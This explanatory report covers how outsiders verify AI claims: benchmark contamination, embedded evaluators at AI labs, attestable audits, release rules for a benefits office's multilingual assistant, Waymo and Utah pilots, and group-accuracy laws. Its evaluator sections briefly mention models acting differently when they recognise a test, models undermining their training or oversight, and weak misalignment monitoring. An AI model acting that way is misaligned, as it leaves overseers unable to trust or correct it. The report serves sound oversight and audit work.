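Knowing what a model was trained on helps outsiders check its reported scores, as a case from July 2026 shows. The training data for Soofi S, a German and English language model funded by the German government, turned out to include rephrased questions from GPQA, the family of science questions that includes GPQA Diamond. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists each dataset in the roughly 27 trillion tokens of training text, with its public name, its size and how often it was repeated, as well as datasets the team considered but left out. An outsider can use such a list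 to trace a model's score to the files that may have inflated it. The report now leaves GPQA out of its English and German averages, along with a group of held-out benchmarks that the team has withdrawn.

The case doesn't show that anyone meant to cheat, because developers train on a lot of text that language models have produced by rewording other text, and that text can include test questions by accident. It also doesn't show how many points the rephrased questions added. Measuring that directly would mean training the model again without them, and the original run took about 253,000 hours of graphics chip time.

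Soofi S lost a headline score because its developers were open about their data, while a company that discloses nothing about its training can keep advertising its own GPQA result. This gives developers a reason to disclose less. For a buyer, a company's silence about contamination is not evidence that there is none.

Keeping the questions private is the better protection, but it works only as long as they stay private. OpenAI cited growing contamination as a reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public.

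### Working inside the developer

Some claims can't be checked by any test of the finished model. For example, an outsider with ordinary access can't check a developer's claim that its monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved during internal use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives three reasons why testing only the final version isn't enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Serious harm could arise while the developer is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

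METR has done the most detailed published work of this kind. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

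In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read Anthropic's internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, with no way to tell.

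The November reviews went further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

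The estimate is uncertain even without the redactions. One index of benchmark scores was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

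METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning for themselves. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least lets readers know where the gaps are.

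METR's access also showed that Anthropic's public and private reports worded one claim differently. The public report in August had said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was true of the central estimate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

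### Who pays, who may redact and who may publish

An evaluator who depends on the developer for money, access or permission to publish has a reason to be gentle. The terms that became public in autumn 2026 differ on each point:

| Evaluation | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October review | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
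| METR at Anthropic, November assessment | Eleven weeks, with internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays, but Apollo can explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing internal alignment tests | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

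Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff were getting access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that there were six of them, with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require certain redactions but can't veto what METR publishes. This is an improvement on the October review, which Anthropic could have stopped altogether.

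OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest, as well as waiting periods. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. The projects are also narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo will look at whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with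 OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The benefits office could not learn from either project whether a model works in Vietnamese.

METR looks fairly independent of Anthropic financially. It took no payment for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

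Critics see other kinds of dependence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR is there by invitation.

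Gyges is right about the authority, and this is the more serious problem. The social ties haven't prevented METR from publishing findings that embarrassed Anthropic, including that Anthropic's public report understated its progress. But nobody outside can know which findings a friendlier evaluator would soften, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back is tempted to soften them even without friendships. Complete outsiders don't have that temptation, but they couldn't have compared the private report with the public one. Readers are best served by having both insiders who must disclose their terms and outsiders who repeat whatever tests they can. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

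Developers do have reasons for secrecy. Details of safeguards could help people get around them, and details of training could help competitors, including less careful ones. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses. A developer that hands over unreleased model weights has to trust the evaluator's security as well as its discretion.

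These reasons support on-site work, secure equipment and narrow redactions, but not a right to veto a conclusion, since a competitor learns no secrets from a statement like "the evidence does not rule out this risk". The evaluator should be free to say when a redaction removes evidence that a conclusion depends on, as METR was. It would also help if a second evaluator could read the full text and judge only whether each redaction was necessary.

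### Standards and laws for evaluators

Financial auditing has settled rules about who counts as independent, but AI evaluators are only starting to write theirs. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants auditing to become routine at the leading companies. Its *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is close to the limited outside testing that developers already allow, and the highest would be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. Readers can judge from the level how much an auditor could have found, which they can't do from a statement that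 "independent experts tested the model."

The law leaves developers considerable choice about whether to use outside evaluators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The Act's voluntary code of practice commits signatories to using outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is also voluntary. All of these measures concern severe risks, so an office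 that wants an independent check of, for example, accuracy in Vietnamese has to write it into the contract.

### Proving which model produced a result

Even an embedded evaluator usually takes it on trust that the model on the test machine is the one that customers get. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to replace that trust with a signed record. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Applied to System A, an audit would go roughly like this:

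1. The vendor and the auditor agree on the test software. Each calculates its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters a single character.
2. The vendor encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the 1,000 enquiries, so that neither can see the other's material.
3. The sealed environment loads the agreed software. The chip calculates the software's hash and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
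4. Both sides check the signature and the hash. Only if these are right do they send the keys that unlock the model and the enquiries.
5. The software runs the test inside the sealed environment, then issues a signed statement with the hashes of the model, the test and the software, and the score.
6. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate, without seeing the model or the enquiries.

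Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. The sealed environment doesn't have to slow a model much. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to language models. Setting up the audit and agreeing on the software would probably cost more than the computing.

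The method requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine, instead of the vendor. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from secure Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server. In an audit, the developer has an obvious motive to tamper and may own the server, so the test should run on a machine that somebody else controls.

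A valid signature also doesn't prevent some familiar problems. The vendor could run the audit ten times and publish only the best statement, unless the software records every run in a public log. If the enquiries had leaked, the vendor could train System A on them beforehand. It could also pass the audit with one model and sell another, unless the live service also runs in a sealed environment and shows customers the same model hash.

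*Zero-knowledge proofs* do not rely on the hardware. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then computes a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer from the question. Anyone can check the proof, and a false one has a negligible chance of passing. However, the proofs are slow to make. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers one after another would take about ten days. The proofs also require whole-number arithmetic, so they apply to a slightly rounded version of the model that customers use.

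Spot checks reduce the number of proofs needed. The vendor commits to all 1,000 answers before the auditor chooses 30 at random and requests proofs for them. If the vendor had forged 100 answers, the auditor would catch at least one forgery about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it had forged only ten, the chance would be about 26%, but ten forged answers could raise the score by no more than 1 percentage point.

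Proofs of this kind are most useful when the auditor can't have the model and the questions can't be made public, as with tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The benefits office doesn't need one to find out how accurate System A is, because it can send new enquiries to the same service its applicants will use, without telling the vendor which ones are tests.

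## Deciding on use and testing again after release

Suppose the benefits office has sent System A its own unannounced enquiries and now trusts the results. System A got 92% right in English, 82% in Spanish and 60% in Vietnamese. System B got 89%, 84% and 75% on the same 1,000 enquiries. The office still has to choose a rule for turning these scores into a decision, and reasonable rules lead to different choices.

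### Three rules and three decisions

One rule sets a minimum accuracy for every group, which the lower end of the group's 95% interval must meet. If the office requires 80%, System A passes in English, where the interval runs from 88.9% to 95.1%, and clearly fails in Vietnamese. In Spanish the interval runs from 77.7% to 86.3%, so the office can't yet tell whether the true accuracy reaches 80%. If it is 82%, the office would have to mark about 1,400 Spanish enquiries to lift the lower end above 80%. System B also passes only in English, where it is slightly worse than System A. Under this rule, the office would release System A in English only.

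Another rule limits how far performance in any language may fall below the best. Suppose the upper end of the interval for the gap may not exceed 20 points. System A fails because its gap is 32 points. System B has a gap of 14 points with a margin of 5.5, so the upper end is 19.5 and it just passes. This rule leads to releasing System B in all three languages.

The office could instead weigh the harms against those of its present service. Suppose clerks now answer 70% of English and Spanish enquiries in time, but only 40% of Vietnamese ones, because the one clerk who reads Vietnamese spends most of the day on English. The office counts a late answer as one unit of harm. It counts a wrong answer as 1.25 units, since an applicant may act on it. To keep the sums simple, assume that clerks make no mistakes and that the assistants are never late. The harm per quarter is then:

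| | Enquiries | Clerks only | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16,000 | 4,800 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Spanish | 3,000 | 900 | 675 | 600 |
| Vietnamese | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 313 |
| **Total** | 20,000 | **6,300** | **2,775** | **3,113** |

This rule leads to releasing System A in all three languages, including the one where it gets 40% of answers wrong.

Each rule has a weakness. A minimum doesn't depend on how good the present service is, so it can keep a mediocre assistant from people who now wait weeks for a reply. A limit on gaps doesn't depend on how good the answers are overall, so a vendor could meet it by making the English answers worse. Weighing harms favors System A only because its lead over System B in English outweighs System B's lead in the other two languages, which have far fewer users. The result also depends on how much more harmful than a late answer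 someone judges a wrong answer to be. If a wrong answer is twice as harmful, System A is better than the clerks only in English, which leads to the same recommendation as the minimum.

The office can avoid trading one group's losses against another's gains by weighing harms within each language. It would then choose System A for English and System B for Spanish and Vietnamese, although their scores in Spanish are too close to tell which is better. A gap between groups is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a rule for release. A minimum standard is worth keeping for errors that applicants can't undo, such as a missed deadline that costs them a payment.

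### Between full release and none

The office doesn't have to treat every enquiry alike:

| Option | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks answer every enquiry in one language | The system clearly fails there and the group is small | Longer waits |
| The system drafts and a clerk approves | Accuracy is uncertain and a clerk reads the language | Clerks approve wrong answers that sound fluent |
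| The system answers only some topics | Accuracy varies by topic | The software misjudges the topic |
| The system serves a small share of users | Test results are good but live experience is short | Rare failures don't appear |

For Vietnamese enquiries, a human clerk may be better than either system. If System A takes over the English enquiries, the clerk who reads Vietnamese has time for the Vietnamese ones. There are about 16 each working day, which take less than three hours at ten minutes each. If the clerk answers 80% of them in time, the harm in Vietnamese falls to 200 units. With System A handling English and Spanish, the total harm is then 2,475 units, which is lower than if either system handled all three languages.

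The second office, where half the enquiries are in Vietnamese, would need about four full-time clerks to do the same for 20,000 enquiries a quarter. Handling enquiries by hand for a group the system serves poorly takes the fewest staff when the group is small, which is also when the group's poor results are hardest to see in the overall score.

For Spanish, the office could limit System A to enquiries about documents and deadlines. The system got 38 of 40 of these right, and the Wilson interval for that result, 83% to 99%, is above the minimum. The office's fixed list didn't include this combination of language and topic, so the office should confirm the result on new enquiries. Until then, clerks can approve the drafts.

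A partial release needs a condition for ending it. The office could let System A answer in Vietnamese once a new version gets at least 84% right on 400 fresh enquiries, which would put the lower end of the interval just above 80%. Until then, the office should measure how long Vietnamese speakers wait, because a temporary arrangement that nobody reviews can leave them with permanently slower service.

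### Waymo on streets and freeways

California made a partial decision of this kind on 11 November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets, where the company provides more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

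Waymo reports that over 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. But these figures were not enough to answer the DMV's question. Waymo explains in its notes on an earlier edition of the data that the comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

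The DMV's evidence on freeways was a series of incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", and reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo had gradually brought back freeway rides from late July.

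Waymo says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. If so, a count of crashes would not include them, however dangerous they were for the road workers.

The ban is defensible because the failure had returned after a supposed fix, and a mistake at freeway speed among people on foot could kill several of them. Still, we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, and the three cars at Burlingame may have shared one fault. Human drivers enter closures too, and some passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway will drive themselves. The DMV limited the ban's drawbacks by applying it only to the condition where the failures occurred.

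The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and can use these tests to collect the missing evidence. If the cars handled 300 varied closures without an error, the true failure rate would probably be below 1%.

The evidence for city streets is much better, though it also varies by place and by measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, made its own estimate in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would typically report to the police. The table compares its results with Waymo's figures for injury crashes up to March 2026.

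| | Waymo, crashes with injuries | IIHS, crashes people would report |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 72% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 62% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 79% fewer | 4% more |
| **All cities studied** | **82% fewer** | **68% fewer** |

San Francisco ranks as Waymo's best city in one column and second worst in the other. The Austin result in the IIHS study comes from a small sample, and the whole study is based on 64 driverless crashes. The two sources also cover different periods and kinds of crash. When IIHS counted only injury crashes, it found 81% fewer across all cities, close to Waymo's figure.

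The reported reduction in injury crashes also depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo adjusts that rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which gives 7.25 human injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are close, at 0.70 and 0.57, so most of the difference between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and 72% reduction in Phoenix comes from the difference in human rates.

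Waymo's average also combines many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. Waymo replies that dividing the miles more finely would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up a growing share, and that it tests each new version separately before release. These points are reasonable, but a regulator deciding about the current version still needs the results of those tests.

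### Utah's staged prescribing

In October 2026 Utah let an AI from the company Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts a year.

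Because this pilot was the first of its kind, the state had no record of live use to divide by age, skin tone or type of acne when it gave permission. The reviews are meant to produce that evidence. Their stages depend on the number of patients, however, and 100 patients can say little about a small group. Suppose a tenth of them have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see, and the physician agrees with every prescription:

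| Patients reviewed | Wilson interval, all patients | Patients with dark skin | Wilson interval, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 500 | 99% to 100% | 50 | 93% to 100% |

Utah could loosen review for all patients after the first stage while the AI was still wrong for a quarter of those with dark skin. After the 500th patient, a random weekly sample of 20 would include about two patients with dark skin, so collecting another 100 would take most of the pilot's year. The state could fix this by requiring a set number of reviewed cases in each group before loosening review for that group, and by sampling small groups more heavily afterwards.

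The plan is easier to defend because a poorly chosen acne cream usually does little lasting harm and the restricted list rules out the riskiest drugs. The same stages would be reckless for a blood thinner. Physicians' agreement doesn't measure whether patients' skin improved, and finding that out would require following up with the patients.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added two other AI pilots at the same time, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. A good result for acne would not be evidence for using AI in either of them.

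### Testing again

The benefits office's results describe one version of System A and one quarter's enquiries. To find out whether they still hold, the office should draw a random sample of live enquiries in each language the system serves. For Spanish, about 21 enquiries a week would be enough to give a month's sample about an 80% chance of showing a fall in accuracy from 82% to 62%. Detecting a fall to 72% with the same chance would take a quarter's sample. Clerks should mark the answers without knowing which version gave them.

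Frequent testing increases the chance of false alarms. An office that tested one language every week at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changed. It can check the figures weekly for signs of a large drop and use a planned quarterly test to detect smaller changes.

Some changes call for a test immediately:

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new model version, prompt or search tool | Old and new versions on the same enquiries, by language, before switching |
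| Changed users, such as a newly arrived community | Fresh enquiries from the new group, and the overall score with the new shares |
| A new benefit rule | Enquiries about that rule, with updated official answers |
| A serious error | Similar enquiries in the log, then a random sample of that type |

The results by language matter most when a new version arrives. If the system answered everyone, a version that gained one point in English and lost ten in Vietnamese would get 60 more enquiries right each quarter, so anyone choosing by overall score would switch.

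Complaints can't replace the random sample. Suppose System A answers in every language, and English speakers complain about one wrong answer in ten, while Vietnamese speakers complain about one in 50. Vietnamese speakers may not know how to complain, or may fear losing their benefits. The office would receive 128 complaints in English and eight in Vietnamese, which is eight per 1,000 enquiries in both languages, although the error rates are 8% and 40%. Complaints are still useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for, as long as the office doesn't treat the number of complaints as an error rate.

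The office also has to record how many enquiries each group sends, since failures alone don't give a rate. US regulators lack the equivalent figure, miles driven, for most companies that run driverless cars. IIHS says companies must report crashes to the federal database but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies don't, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. IIHS concludes that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

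### What the law requires

Some laws require evidence by group, but none of the ones below would give the benefits office everything it needs.

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to document its accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to serve, as well as its overall accuracy. The developer's instructions to buyers must include performance for those groups "when appropriate". The developer must also check its data for bias and monitor the system after release. High-risk fields include employment, education and access to essential services.

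These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, with a grace period for some systems already on the market. The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should help developers test for bias when they don't know which groups their users belong to.

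Even when the duties apply, the Act will set no minimum accuracy for a group and no limit on gaps between groups. It doesn't list the groups to report, and the full documentation goes to the authorities on request rather than to the public. An assistant that only answers questions about benefits may not count as high-risk, whereas one that decided who was eligible would. A European office in the same position might therefore have to ask in its contract for results on how the assistant performs in Vietnamese.

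New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

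A ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8, the traditional warning level in US employment guidelines, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The ratio also comes without a margin of error. With 100 applicants in each group, the 10-point gap has a margin of 13 points and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, the margin is about 4 points.

The law doesn't require any measure of accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1, and so would one that picked the best white applicants and the worst Black applicants at the same rate. The required audit doesn't cover age or disability, and an auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In some cases the audit can use other employers' data, so it may not describe the jobs or applicants at the company that publishes it.

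Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in two years. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know it rejected them, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

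US rules for medical AI depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. If it does, the FDA usually reviews it before sale, and most AI devices pass by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends reporting results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and across clinical sites and equipment. Guidance isn't binding, unlike the FDA's regulation on new drugs.

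A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device. The manufacturer can then update its model without a new application if the update stays within the plan and passes its tests. This speeds up improvements, but the plan protects a small group only if it includes a separate test for that group.

Software that advises clinicians is not legally a device if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves, so the FDA doesn't check its accuracy for any patients. A federal anti-discrimination rule from 2024 fills part of this gap. It requires hospitals and other covered providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule doesn't cover tools without such inputs, even if they work much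 worse for some patients. It also doesn't require hospitals to measure accuracy by group among their own patients.
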